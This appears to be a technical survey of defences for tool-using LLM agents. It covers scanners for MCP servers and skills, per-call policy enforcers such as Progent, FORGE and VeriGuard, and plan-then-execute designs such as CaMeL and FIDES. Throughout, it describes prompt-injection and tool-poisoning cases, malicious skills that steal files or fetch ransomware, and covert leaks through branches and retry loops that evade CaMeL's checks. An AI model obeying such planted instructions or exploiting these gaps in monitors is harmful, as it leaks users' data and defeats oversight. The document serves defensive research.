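Many agents reach their tools through servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examined 53 recorded flaws in such servers. In 43 of them, untrusted input could reach a dangerous operation, and 27 let an attacker run commands. Most appeared when an agent called a tool. The agent's model writes the arguments of those calls, so a prompt injection could supply the harmful value without the attacker contacting the server.

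Standard lists of untrusted data sources are poorly suited to agent software. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) explains that an analyser for websites treats web requests as the source of untrusted data, whereas an analyser for agents needs sources and sinks that follow data from the prompt through the model to the tool. The paper recommends applying static rules first and semantic reasoning second, to reduce the work of sorting warnings and to catch flaws that depend on a policy. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) describes MCP-BiFlow, which divides the work in a similar way to IRIS. Ordinary code finds where each tool begins and traces the data, and a model decides only the cases where it is unclear whether something is a source or a working safeguard.

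Two other tools have opposite weaknesses, according to *AgentLens* (2026). Agent Audit scans an agent's code and configuration files without running them, so it may report a risk that can never arise in the agent's real workflow. AgentFuzz runs the agent on many varied prompts chosen to reach a sink, which gives better evidence that a flaw is real. But it looks for flaws that a single prompt can trigger and misses those that require several weaknesses in sequence.

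### Scanning skills

A skill is a folder that an agent uses to learn a new kind of task. It contains written instructions, usually in a file called SKILL.md, and often scripts. Scanning skills differs from scanning ordinary software because the author may be the attacker and the harmful part may be in plain English.

In *From Instructions to Exploits*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a skill for editing PowerPoint files whose instructions end by requiring a backup. The backup script uploads the presentation to a stranger's server. The instruction looks routine, and many legitimate scripts upload files, so a scanner has to examine the instruction and the script together to detect the theft.

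Scanners that rely only on rules do well when an attack leaves traces in code. In *SkillsMetric*, Chen and Ji (2026) built 2,266 adversarial skills of 16 types and ran a purely static scanner on them. It caught 93% of the skills that steal data but only 42% of those that manipulate the agent in ordinary language, and none of those that damage the computer with common commands. In *AgentTrap* (2026), the best outside static scanner flagged 50 of 91 malicious tasks, while VirusTotal, a service that checks for known viruses, flagged none.

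Zhao and colleagues apply the IRIS idea to instructions written in English. Their scanner, SCS, has a model translate each instruction into simple statements from a fixed list of operations, such as reading a file or sending data to a web address. SCS joins these statements to the script's code in one graph, then tracks three properties of each value through the graph: how trustworthy it is, how sensitive it is, and what kinds of operation produced it. SCS makes nearly all its decisions with fixed rules. For example, it raises an alert when sensitive data reaches an operation that sends it out. The only decision left to the model is whether text that seems to tell the agent to ignore its safety rules is a real instruction or a quotation.

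The researchers compared scanners on 234 skills, half of them malicious, after checking each skill by hand. They ran each model-based scanner with five models. The table gives averages for those scanners, with false alarm rates calculated from the published accuracy and recall.

| Scanner | Method | Precision | Recall | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillFortify | rules only | 57% | 92% | 68% |
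| SkillLeakBench | rules only | 74% | 47% | 16% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | model-based | 82% | 84% | 18% |
| MalSkills | patterns and model | 62% | 94% | 60% |
| SCS | model translates, rules decide | 80% | 95% | 24% |

SCS and MalSkills both combine the two methods, but SCS has the best balance of precision and recall, while MalSkills raises a false alarm on most harmless skills. How a scanner divides the work between the methods evidently matters more than whether it uses both. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, SCS and AI-Infra-Guard had almost the same accuracy, at 88.9% and 88.5%. With GPT-OSS-120B, a weaker open model, SCS scored 84.6% and AI-Infra-Guard 69.7%. The fixed rules therefore seem most useful when the scanner runs on a weaker model. SCS also used about a quarter as much model text, which makes it cheaper to run.

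This still doesn't cleanly test the combination. The researchers did no ablation of SCS, because its rules need the translation as input. They checked the translation separately, and the models got between 92.5% and 94.5% of 400 instruction steps fully right. Few studies of agent tools compare rules alone, a model alone and the same two together, so the best evidence for combining them still comes from ordinary software.

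A scanner's score also depends on how researchers chose the test cases. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.7% precision and 82.5% recall, measured against human labels, for a scanner that combines static analysis with model-based classifiers. The scanner found a vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 public skills, but its definition of a vulnerability includes careless habits as well as malice. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports 99.6% precision for its own pipeline, and at most 1.1% for a pattern-based scanner whose rules flag even a harmless Python function for text searches. However, its labelled set of 300 skills favours the pipeline, because the harmless skills came only from those that static analysis had not flagged and the malicious ones came from the pipeline's own confirmed finds.

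Zhao and colleagues also ran SCS on 66,157 skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace for OpenClaw. SCS flagged 2,473, and human reviewers confirmed 627 of them as malicious after examining the evidence, including records of test runs. At the benchmark's 24% false alarm rate, SCS would have flagged more than 15,000 harmless skills. The benchmark rate may be higher because its harmless half included many of the most-installed skills, which may do more things that resemble an attack. Two publishers published 88% of the confirmed malicious skills, so the 627 probably represent far fewer distinct tricks. Nobody reviewed the skills that SCS passed, so its recall on the marketplace is unknown.

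Some scanners save money by running cheap checks first and sending only suspicious skills to a model. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) describes one that adds a jury of several models for the riskiest cases. Such a scanner's recall can't exceed that of its first stage, because skills that pass the cheap checks never reach the models. Chen and Ji's results suggest that these checks might miss most attacks written in plain language.

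### Checking code the agent has just written

A coding agent writes new software as it works, so nobody can scan that software before the agent starts. Meta's LlamaFirewall, a set of open-source guards for agents, includes CodeShield, which checks this code after the model writes it and before anyone uses it. CodeShield uses Semgrep and simple text matching to compare the code with rules for known insecure patterns, and the surrounding system can then block the code or warn the developer. This is useful even when nobody is attacking the agent, because models also write insecure code by accident.

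Rules of this kind catch only mistakes that someone has already described. Semgrep found 7 of the 105 Java flaws in Li, Jiang and colleagues' comparison. CodeShield's results could differ because it has its own rules and checks new code instead of searching old projects, but code that passes could still be unsafe. The advantage of rules is speed. Semgrep took well under a minute per project on average, while Codex took about 15 minutes and cost $5.38. A builder could run fixed rules on every piece of code and have a coding agent do a full review only of code that is about to go into use.

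### What a clean scan cannot show

Even a perfect scanner would check only what it was given. Zhao and colleagues note that SCS recognises a well-known password location as sensitive, but may miss the same passwords in a file whose name is uninformative or generated as the program runs.

Text that the agent reads later is a harder problem. If an agent has one tool that searches the web and another that runs code, any web page might influence what code it runs. That influence passes through the model, and the program's code doesn't show which pages will change the model's choice. An analyser that treats everything the model writes as untrusted will flag almost every agent that has both tools, while one that treats the model's output as safe will miss attacks made through web pages. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a poisoned search result tells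 an agent to send its findings to an outside address before doing anything else, and the agent then calls a different tool from the one it would otherwise have called. Neither tool has a flaw, and finding the cause requires a record of what the agent read and did.

Tools can also change after someone has approved them. Liu and colleagues consider attackers who take over the account behind a legitimate skill. The unauthorised version of Cline spread in much the same way. It added an install script that a scan of the previous version would not have found. A skill is usually approved once and then keeps its permissions. In December 2025, researchers at the security group Cato CTRL demonstrated a skill for making GIF images that could quietly download and run ransomware. A scanner can detect that a skill downloads something, but it can't determine what the server will send later.

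*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes tool poisoning, in which an attacker plants instructions in a tool's name or description, which the agent reads when it decides what to call. Whoever runs a tool server can rewrite a description after the scan without changing the tool's code.

One remedy is to record a digital fingerprint of every file and description during the scan. If anything changes afterward, the agent can't load the tool until someone scans it again. This works well for skills stored on the user's own machine, but it can't cover code on a remote server, which can change while its descriptions stay the same, or anything a skill downloads while it runs. For those, safety depends on limiting what each tool call is allowed to do.

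## Setting rules for each tool call

To limit a tool call, an engineer has to turn a sentence such as "the assistant must never send a private file to a stranger" into tests that code can run. Code can check whether an address is on a list, for example, but not whether its owner is a stranger. The engineer works out which tools could do the harm, which of their arguments determine whether a call is harmful, and which values are acceptable. In the meeting example, only the email tool can send a file, and the arguments that matter are its recipients and attachments.

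Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, build each rule from an effect (allow or forbid), the name of a tool, conditions on the arguments, and a fallback for blocked calls. The fallback can stop the agent, ask the user or return an error message. In a simplified version of their notation, a policy for the meeting reminder might be:

```
forbid  send_email     when any attachment is in the folder "private"
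allow   read_calendar  when day == "Thursday"
allow   send_email     when every recipient is in attendees
                       and there are no attachments
```

The first rule could apply to every task, while the other two are only for this request. Progent checks "forbid" rules before "allow" rules and refuses any call that no rule allows, so the assistant can't search the user's files. By default, Progent also gives the agent the reason for a refusal and a reminder of the user's request, so the agent can continue the task.

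The policy is incomplete because nobody has filled in `attendees`. The user said "everyone attending Thursday's meeting", and the names are in a calendar entry that an outsider may have written. Someone must either write a looser rule before the assistant opens the calendar or complete the rule afterward.

### A policy written before the agent reads anything

A person can write rules in advance, but the same rules then have to suit every task. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) tested such rules on 20 office tasks with an agent that used Gemini 1.5 Pro. Under a strict policy that blocked every change to files or mail, the agent completed none of the tasks. Under a loose policy that blocked only deletions, it completed 12.2 on average, compared with 14.0 under no policy, but the loose policy didn't stop it from forwarding mail when it shouldn't.

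The Conseca system has a model write a new policy for each request. The model reads the request and context the developer has chosen to trust, such as usernames, email addresses and file names. It never reads the contents of emails or files, where an outsider could have planted text. For each tool, the policy states whether the agent may use it, what form its arguments must take, and why, in plain English that a person can check. Ordinary code then enforces the policy.

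With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks. The researchers also planted an email with instructions to forward all messages about urgent security flaws. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task but one, in which the user had told the agent to follow any instructions in urgent emails. The trial was small and used invented tasks, and the planted email wasn't designed to get past Conseca.

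In one sample policy, the user asks for replies to any urgent work emails, and the model writes a rule that each reply's subject must contain the word "urgent". That rule would reject a reply headed "Server down" and accept an unimportant one with "urgent" in its subject. The rules are also written as text patterns, which are easy to get subtly wrong. For example, a pattern that looks for "@work.com" anywhere in an address accepts a longer address with that text in the middle. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest simpler tests, such as whether an address ends with specific text.

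For the meeting reminder, Conseca could let the agent email any company address, but without attachments. That would stop the private file from leaving, but it would also stop the reminder from reaching an attendee at another company. If the user says "carry out the tasks in my manager's email", nobody can predict the necessary tool calls without reading the email.

### A policy that changes as results arrive

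Progent lets a model revise the rules during the task, and uses code to control the revisions:

1. A model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes the first policy.
2. After each tool call, the model decides whether that kind of call could justify new rules. It does not see the result at this point, so planted text can't influence the decision.
3. If the answer is yes, the model reads the result and drafts a new policy.
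4. A solver compares the new policy with the old one. The solver is a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions.

Write A(P) for the set of all tool calls that a policy P allows. The new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy must not allow any call that the old one refused. The solver checks this by searching for such a call. If it finds one, the change counts as an expansion and takes effect only once a person approves it or a setting chosen beforehand permits it. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can therefore shrink but not grow, a guarantee that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

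Suppose the first policy lets the assistant send emails without attachments to any company address. After reading the calendar, the model restricts the recipients to the attendees, and the change takes effect immediately. If the planted sentence leads the model to allow a stranger's address and an attachment, the solver detects an expansion. It also detects one if the model adds a genuine attendee from another company, because it compares only the permissions and not the reasons for changing them. The approver therefore has to distinguish the legitimate expansion from the malicious one.

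### What Progent's results measure

With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents stayed about as useful on both benchmarks. For AgentDojo, they added a hand-written rule allowing harmless read-only tools. They also left out two attacks that steer the agent from one legitimate hotel to another, which they consider outside Progent's scope.

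In these tests, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the low rates come from GPT-4o's skill at writing rules and from code that enforced them. The researchers also tried other arrangements on AgentDojo:

| Arrangement | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Model writes the first policy, which never changes | 2.5% |
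| Model revises the policy, all expansions approved | 1.0% |
| Model revises the policy, a person reviews it | 0% |

Refusing all expansions gave slightly better security than approving them all. Most of the protection evidently comes from the first policy, which the model writes before it reads anything untrusted. Revising the policy mainly helps the agent finish tasks whose details emerge along the way. The 0% in the last row depends on a reviewer careful enough to notice a malicious address. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so the reviewer wouldn't have much to read.

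Hand-written rules also reduced attack success on ASB to 0%, compared with 3.9% for the model's rules. Most of the model's failures involved attack tools with names and descriptions much like those of tools the task needed. Unlike the model, the people writing rules knew which tools to trust, so the comparison is better evidence that this knowledge helps than that people write better rules.

Progent also helped agents that already resist injection on their own. The attack success rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5% with Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, and from 4.8% to 0.3% with Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injection. In both cases, the rules blocked more than 90% of the attacks that got past the model's own training.

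### Rules about what led to a call

Progent's rules test one call at a time. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, a reference monitor whose rules can also refer to earlier events. Engineers write the rules in Datalog, a logic language from database research. In the two rules below, ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and":

```
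Deny(a)    :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
```

The first rule blocks any action that depends on untrusted input and sends sensitive data outside the company. The second labels anything that depends on a "tainted" event as tainted too, and a similar rule does the same for secrets. FORGE records messages, tool calls and results in a dependency graph. Before an action runs, FORGE works out which rules apply, and a single denial overrides any permission. Datalog evaluation always finishes, and in one test the typical check took under a millisecond.

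These rules allow the meeting reminder even if some attendees work elsewhere, because the email doesn't depend on a private file, although it does depend on an outsider's invitation. An email that carries the private file to a stranger meets all three conditions, so FORGE blocks it. FORGE treats whatever the model writes as dependent on everything in the model's context, so it would also block a reminder to an outside attendee if the assistant had opened the private file for any reason.

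Palumbo and colleagues compared several controls on AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o. In every row below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Added control | Utility, no attack | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| Model picks the allowed tools in advance | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FORGE with an information-flow policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
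| FORGE with rules on each action and its arguments | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The information-flow policy refuses any consequential call once the context contains untrusted text, which explains its low utility. The rules in the last row instead check whether the user asked for the action's effect and whether its target came from an acceptable source. They preserve nearly twice as much utility with about the same security. But simply choosing the tools in advance preserves more still. Moving from that control to FORGE's detailed rules cuts attack success by 2.2 percentage points and costs 10.9 points of utility, which is a good trade only where a successful attack would be very expensive. (These rates aren't comparable with Progent's, because the undefended agent in this study had an attack success rate of 25.2%, not 39.9%.)

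Rules can also make an agent more useful, if following them is part of the job. τ²-Bench tests customer-service agents that must obey long written policies on refunds, cancellations and baggage, with no attacker involved. Palumbo and colleagues translated those policies into Datalog and used FORGE to enforce them on three models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview). Average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, although Gemini's success on airline tasks fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. When FORGE blocked a mistake, it identified the broken rule, and the agent could often correct itself.

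### What a proof covers

If a model writes the rules, an engineer would like proof that they are right. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, have a model turn a request in ordinary language into a small program p that allows or denies an action. The model also writes conditions that p must meet. It then asks the user about anything ambiguous, or picks the likeliest meaning if nobody is available, and runs p on test cases. Finally, a program called Nagini tries to prove a statement of the form:

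{ C_pre } p { C_post }

This means that if condition C_pre holds when p starts, C_post holds when p ends. For the reminder, C_post might be that p returns "allow" only if every recipient is an attendee and there are no attachments. A proof covers every possible list of recipients, not just the ones someone tested. If the proof fails, the model uses the error to revise its work.

The proof doesn't establish that C_post is what the user wanted. If the model omitted attachments from both the program and the condition, Nagini would still verify the faulty program. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that a person still has to check the conditions. Errors can also arise later, when a model reads the agent's inputs and outputs and fills in p's arguments. If it extracts the wrong recipient, even a correct program makes the wrong decision. Progent avoids this problem by taking the arguments directly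 from the tool call.

On ASB with Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriGuard cut average attack success from 51.9% to 0%, and the agent completed 63.3% of its tasks. But attack success was already 0% before Nagini's step, so this trial couldn't show any benefit from the proof. A guard model that judged the same information directly also reached 0%, but its agent completed only 40.2% of tasks. This difference in task completion may come more from how VeriGuard responds to a violation than from its rules. When VeriGuard only blocked the offending action, the agent completed 38.1% of tasks. It reached 63.3% only when VeriGuard stopped the specific tool call and also told the agent which rule it had broken. When VeriGuard explained the violation without blocking anything, 11.9% of attacks succeeded.

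VeriGuard's model-written rules beat hand-written ones on Mind2Web-SC, which tests whether a web agent respects limits on what particular users may do. VeriGuard with GPT-4o judged 95.1% of cases correctly, compared with 77.5% for hard-coded rules from an earlier study.

Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes an AWS service, still in preview, in which a model drafts policies from a company's procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. Greenlight then uses mathematical logic to look for conflicting rules and unintended routes to company resources. Staff can see which recorded calls a change would block before they accept it. AWS enforces the approved rules outside the agent, so the agent can't alter them.

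ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, as saying that logic rules out "any way an agent can break a specified rule" and leaves "no chance of misinterpretation". That is reasonable once a rule is in logical form, but a model can still misread a company's procedures when it drafts the rule. Similarly, a model that drafts rules from logs may turn an agent's past overreach into a permission unless a reviewer notices.

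Each of these systems guarantees something narrower than safety:

| System | Guarantee | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | No update adds a permission without approval | The first policy is sound, and the approver judges well |
| FORGE | An action that the policy denies never runs | The policy matches the user's intent, every action passes the monitor, and the recorded facts are right |
| VeriGuard | The program meets its conditions | The conditions match the user's intent, and a model extracts the arguments correctly |
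| Greenlight | An agent can't break an approved rule (AWS's claim) | The approved rules are the ones the company needs |

FORGE's second assumption is that agent code won't open its own network connection by a route FORGE doesn't cover, since its monitor can't stop such code. Progent has a similar gap when it runs as a separate proxy, because calls to the agent's built-in tools don't pass through the proxy. FORGE can also use rules that a model has translated from ordinary language, but Palumbo and colleagues don't guarantee that the translation is correct. They recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule comes from a requirement.

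### How policies fail, and how to notice

A policy that is too strict for the task reduces utility. Narisetty and colleagues reran Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but utility under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%. Success barely fell on banking tasks but dropped from 47.5% to 20.8% on Slack tasks. The agent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. Shi and colleagues saw no such loss of utility with GPT-4o, so the small model's rules are the most likely cause, though the two studies differ in other ways. Narisetty and colleagues also cite results from AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, where Progent and similar systems blocked too much.

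An engineer can find rules that are too tight by running harmless tasks with and without the policy and reading the refused calls. If an agent keeps trying the same sensible call, the policy probably lacks a rule for it. An engineer could have found one such case in Conseca's log. Conseca refused to let the agent create an empty summary file because the task didn't strictly require one, and the agent couldn't find another way forward.

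Rules can also be too loose. *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists six root causes of failure in agent defences. Three concern rules: imprecise control over which tools the agent may use, imprecise control over the tools' arguments, and policies that leave some cases out. Once someone has noticed the problem, an engineer can fix many of these with a more precise rule.

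A harmful act made only of permitted calls is harder to notice because the log contains no refusals. The reminder that asks everyone for their passwords satisfies every rule in the policy at the start of this section, and so would a biased choice between two legitimate hotels. In the FORGE trial, the attacks that still had an effect worked through the agent's final written answer, which the monitor didn't check. Engineers can find such failures only by examining the results of the agent's actions, such as the text of the messages it sent. If the harm comes from the order of the calls, as when an agent reads a private file and then sends an email, a rule that takes earlier events into account can stop it.

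 Planted text can also sway the model that writes the policy, as Willison warned. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of Progent's update step, which a hostile tool result may lead to relax the rules. A swayed update usually shows up as a new permission soon after the agent has read something untrusted. Engineers can catch it by logging every version of the policy next to the tool result that prompted it. (When Shi and colleagues aimed attacks at this step, attack success rose only slightly.)

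Planted text can influence a policy update even when the update adds no permissions. If the first policy allows email to any company address, planted text might persuade the model to narrow the recipients to one colleague the attacker chooses. The solver would accept that change automatically, because the old policy already allowed every remaining call. A strict first policy limits this damage, since the model can then choose only among calls that the user's request justified.

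## Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Planted text does the most harm when it reaches the model that chooses an agent's tool calls. An engineer can prevent this by having the model choose the calls from the user's request alone, before it reads anything an outsider wrote. Ordinary software then carries out the plan. This approach, called plan-then-execute, is simple when a task needs nothing from untrusted text. The meeting reminder is harder because the attendees' names and the meeting's topic are in the calendar entry, so the agent has to use text that the planning model never reads.

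### Two models with different jobs

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two language models. A privileged model receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but it never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text, but it has no tools and can only return a value. The software around them stores each value under a name, and the privileged model refers to the values by name without seeing them.

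For the reminder, the privileged model calls the calendar tool and gets back a name such as EVENT instead of the entry. It then has the quarantined model read the entry that EVENT refers to and return the meeting's topic. The planted sentence about the private file reaches only the quarantined model, which can't open or send files, so the most the sentence can do is cause a false answer.

A false answer can still leak data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives an example in which the plan passes the user's private notes and an outsider's email to the quarantined model, which drafts a reply. An injection in the email makes the model copy the notes into the draft, which the plan then sends to the outsider. The injection doesn't need to add a tool call, because the user's own plan already includes the one that sends the draft.

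### A plan written as code

CaMeL, a 2025 system whose developers include two of AgentDojo's, adds a record of where each value came from. Its privileged model writes the plan as a short program, and an interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and tracks the values. In simplified form, the program for the reminder might be:

```
event = read_calendar("Thursday")
topic = ask_quarantined("What is this meeting about?",
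                        event.description)
send_email(to   = event.attendees,
           body = "Reminder: " + topic + ", " + event.time)
```

The interpreter labels `event.description` as untrusted, so `topic` and the message body become untrusted too. Before it runs `send_email`, the interpreter checks the labels on the recipients and the body against a policy. The planted sentence can't add an attachment, because no line of the program attaches a file and the program was complete before any model read the sentence.

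The labels matter more if the user also says "attach the file named in the invitation". The program then needs a line that opens whichever file is named in the description, and an outsider can name the private file there. The plan is still what the user asked for, but the outsider has chosen one of its values. The interpreter can catch this because only the user is allowed to read the private file and the email is going to other people.

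CaMeL's checks still don't determine whether the agent may take the recipients from an outsider's invitation, and they can't distinguish a real topic from one that asks everyone for their passwords.

These checks can make an agent much less useful. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completes. Dongol's example shows one reason. With labels, the interpreter refuses to send the reply that contains the notes, but it also refuses to send an honest reply, because the quarantined model saw the notes when it wrote both.

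### Leaks through a program's choices

A program can reveal a secret without copying it. Suppose a plan emails an outsider the number 1 if the quarantined model answers "yes" and 0 if it answers "no". Both numbers are public, so each email passes a check on its contents. But if an injection makes the answer depend on the private notes, the outsider learns something about the notes from the number. Dongol proves that labels like those in CaMeL's normal mode allow this leak. CaMeL also has a strict mode, which is designed to stop the leak by labeling values with the conditions that led to them.

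Tracking conditions is easy to get wrong. Garby and colleagues confirm that CaMeL blocks an email that the program would send only if a secret account balance is above some threshold. They also describe a less direct leak, in which the program changes a public value only if a secret condition is true. When the condition is false, the program skips the change, and CaMeL leaves the value labelled public because it adds labels only on the branch it executes. The unchanged value reveals that the condition was false. Researchers have known about this problem since the 1970s.

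They found another gap outside the interpreter. CaMeL runs its interpreter inside an ordinary Python loop that retries after a failure and doesn't track labels. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, in which case the outcome leaks one bit. Most information-flow systems tolerate a leak of about one bit per run, but the loop allows many attempts, so an attacker who exploits it could eventually recover the whole secret.

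These patterns are harder to exploit than a planted instruction, because an outsider who can't influence the program would have to find one already in it. They still limit what a builder can claim for CaMeL. Its developers call a formal proof a "crucial direction" for further work.

### FIDES hides only risky results

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, take a more flexible approach. Their system, FIDES, lets the planning model choose one call at a time, as in an ordinary agent, and controls what it sees between calls:

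1. The tool's software labels each field of a result with how far to trust it and who may read it.
2. FIDES compares each label with the label of the context. If adding the field would make the context less trusted or more confidential, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model chooses the next call and can use variable names as arguments, which FIDES replaces with the stored contents.
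4. Before the call runs, a policy engine checks the labels on the call and its arguments.

For the reminder, FIDES hides the description and the attendees' addresses but shows the planning model any field an outsider couldn't have written. The planning model can send a question about a hidden field to an isolated model without tools, and FIDES stores the answer in another variable. The planning model can also read a variable directly, but this lowers the trust label of the context and may block later tool calls.

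The two basic rules are:

integrity(call) = trusted

recipients ⊆ permitted readers of the message

The first rule stops an outsider's text from triggering an important action. The second stops the private file from reaching the stranger. An engineer can require one or both, depending on the tool.

In their trials, Costa and colleagues allowed an email if it satisfied either rule, with an extra check for untrusted links under the second rule. The reminder is allowed because the model decided to send it before reading any untrusted text, even though the addresses came from an invitation. If the model reads the description and obeys the planted sentence, emailing the private file to a stranger breaks both rules.

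#### Asking for a narrower answer

FIDES can also label a value with its type. If the isolated model may answer only "yes" or "no", an outsider who controls it can pass on at most one bit of information. A choice from k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so a choice from eight options carries at most three. Free text has no such limit and could contain a new instruction.

Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. The planning model asks the isolated model whether the emails contain a request, and reads only the yes-or-no answer. If the answer is "yes", the planning model has the isolated model extract the date, time and participants into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it. A policy could allow the event because an outsider who wrote one of the emails could influence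 the choice of tools only through the one-bit answer.

Garby and colleagues object that such exceptions are hard to audit. When a short answer gets past the policy, a reviewer can't tell from that run whether it was the harmless exception the designers intended or a leak. Costa and colleagues left the feature out of their trials because most of the benchmark's tasks didn't need it, so their results don't show how well it works.

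### How FIDES performed

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an undefended agent on AgentDojo, using GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks against the undefended agent, 20 when the model chose its tools in advance, and none against FIDES with its label checks on. With those checks off, FIDES allowed 21, because the model could still open hidden text and follow instructions in it.

AgentDojo's automatic test recorded three successful attacks on the full system, but the researchers ruled out all three after inspecting them. They also don't count attacks that only change the wording of an answer, such as an injected hotel recommendation, because FIDES isn't meant to stop them.

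The labels also favoured the defence. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This is a clear test of whether the checks work when the labels are right, but a company deploying an agent has no list of the fields attackers will use. If the company wrongly labels a field as trusted, FIDES will show that field's contents to the planning model.

The cost in usefulness was large. The table gives the average share of tasks completed across AgentDojo's four workplaces, with no attack:

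| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 84% | 84% |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES, no label checks | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES, label checks | 50% | 61% |

Label checks halve an ordinary agent's usefulness, because one untrusted result blocks most of the important tools, as it did under FORGE's information-flow policy. Hiding results recovers some of that loss, and more of it with o1, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. Without the checks, o1 completes 78% of tasks in FIDES, close to the ordinary agent's 84%. Most of GPT-4o's difficulty therefore seems to have come from working with hidden values, which a better model can learn to do.

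#### What the planning model still does

Even when it can't read the data, the planning model has to break the task into steps, choose the tools, and decide what to ask about each hidden value. GPT-4o sometimes did this badly. In one Slack task, it fetched a list of channels even though the user had already named the right one. The result lowered the trust label of the context, which interfered with the rest of the task. GPT-4o also confused variable names.

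GPT-4o sometimes succeeded by guessing. In a version of the system that couldn't open hidden values, the model had to find the price of a New Year's gift without reading the payment descriptions. It correctly picked the only payment dated 1 January. Such guesses raise the utility score, but a user would probably prefer an agent that asks for the missing information.

#### What better reasoning can't recover

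Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one fixed sequence of calls completes it whatever the data contains:

there is a sequence p such that, for every possible content d, p completes the task

The reminder is data independent because the plan "read the entry, then email whoever is listed" works for any list. A request to summarise emails and send the summary to a colleague also qualifies if the isolated model writes the summary. A request to carry out today's to-do list doesn't qualify, because the list determines which tools the agent needs.

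Ideally, FIDES would complete every data-independent task under the policies in the trial. The researchers' classification therefore gives a rough ceiling for each workplace:

| Workplace | Data-independent tasks | Completed by FIDES with o1 and label checks |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 95% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 90% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 56.2% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 57.1% | 54.3% |

A stronger model could still improve a lot in Workspace and Travel. In Banking and Slack, o1 was already at or near the ceiling, so nearly all the remaining loss comes from the policy. The ceiling is approximate, because an agent occasionally completes a data-dependent task without reading the data. Models have improved greatly since o1, but a better planner still can't follow instructions it isn't allowed to read.

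### What the proofs cover

The strongest traditional guarantee is noninterference, which means that nothing an outsider can observe depends on the secrets. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive for an agent because it would forbid almost any publicly visible call after the agent had used a tool that might read a secret. They prove a weaker property called explicit secrecy. If two sets of data look the same to an outsider and the agent takes the same steps with both, the visible effects must also be the same. This property doesn't prevent an outsider from learning secrets by observing which steps the agent takes.

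Garby and colleagues try to get closer to noninterference without fixing the agent's design. Their small programming language, LLMbda, attaches a label to every value and to the conversation with the model, and every operation passes labels on. A program can start a side conversation and discard it afterward, or clear the current one. These operations let an engineer write the two-model design as an ordinary program instead of relying on a framework that has it built in.

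LLMbda avoids the branch problem in CaMeL by stopping the program if a secret condition would change something public. Stopping can itself reveal a little, so the main theorem allows for runs that don't finish. Take two starting states that look the same to an outsider. Let P₁ and P₂ be the probabilities of each outcome the outsider might see, and let u₁ and u₂ be the chances that each run never finishes. The theorem implies that:

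distance(P₁, P₂) ≤ (u₁ + u₂) / 2

The distance runs from 0, when the two sets of probabilities are identical, to 1. If the two runs fail to finish 2% and 4% of the time, the distance is at most 3%. If both always finish, the outsider learns nothing from the result. This bound applies to a single run, so ordinary code that kept restarting a blocked agent could bring back the problem in CaMeL's retry loop.

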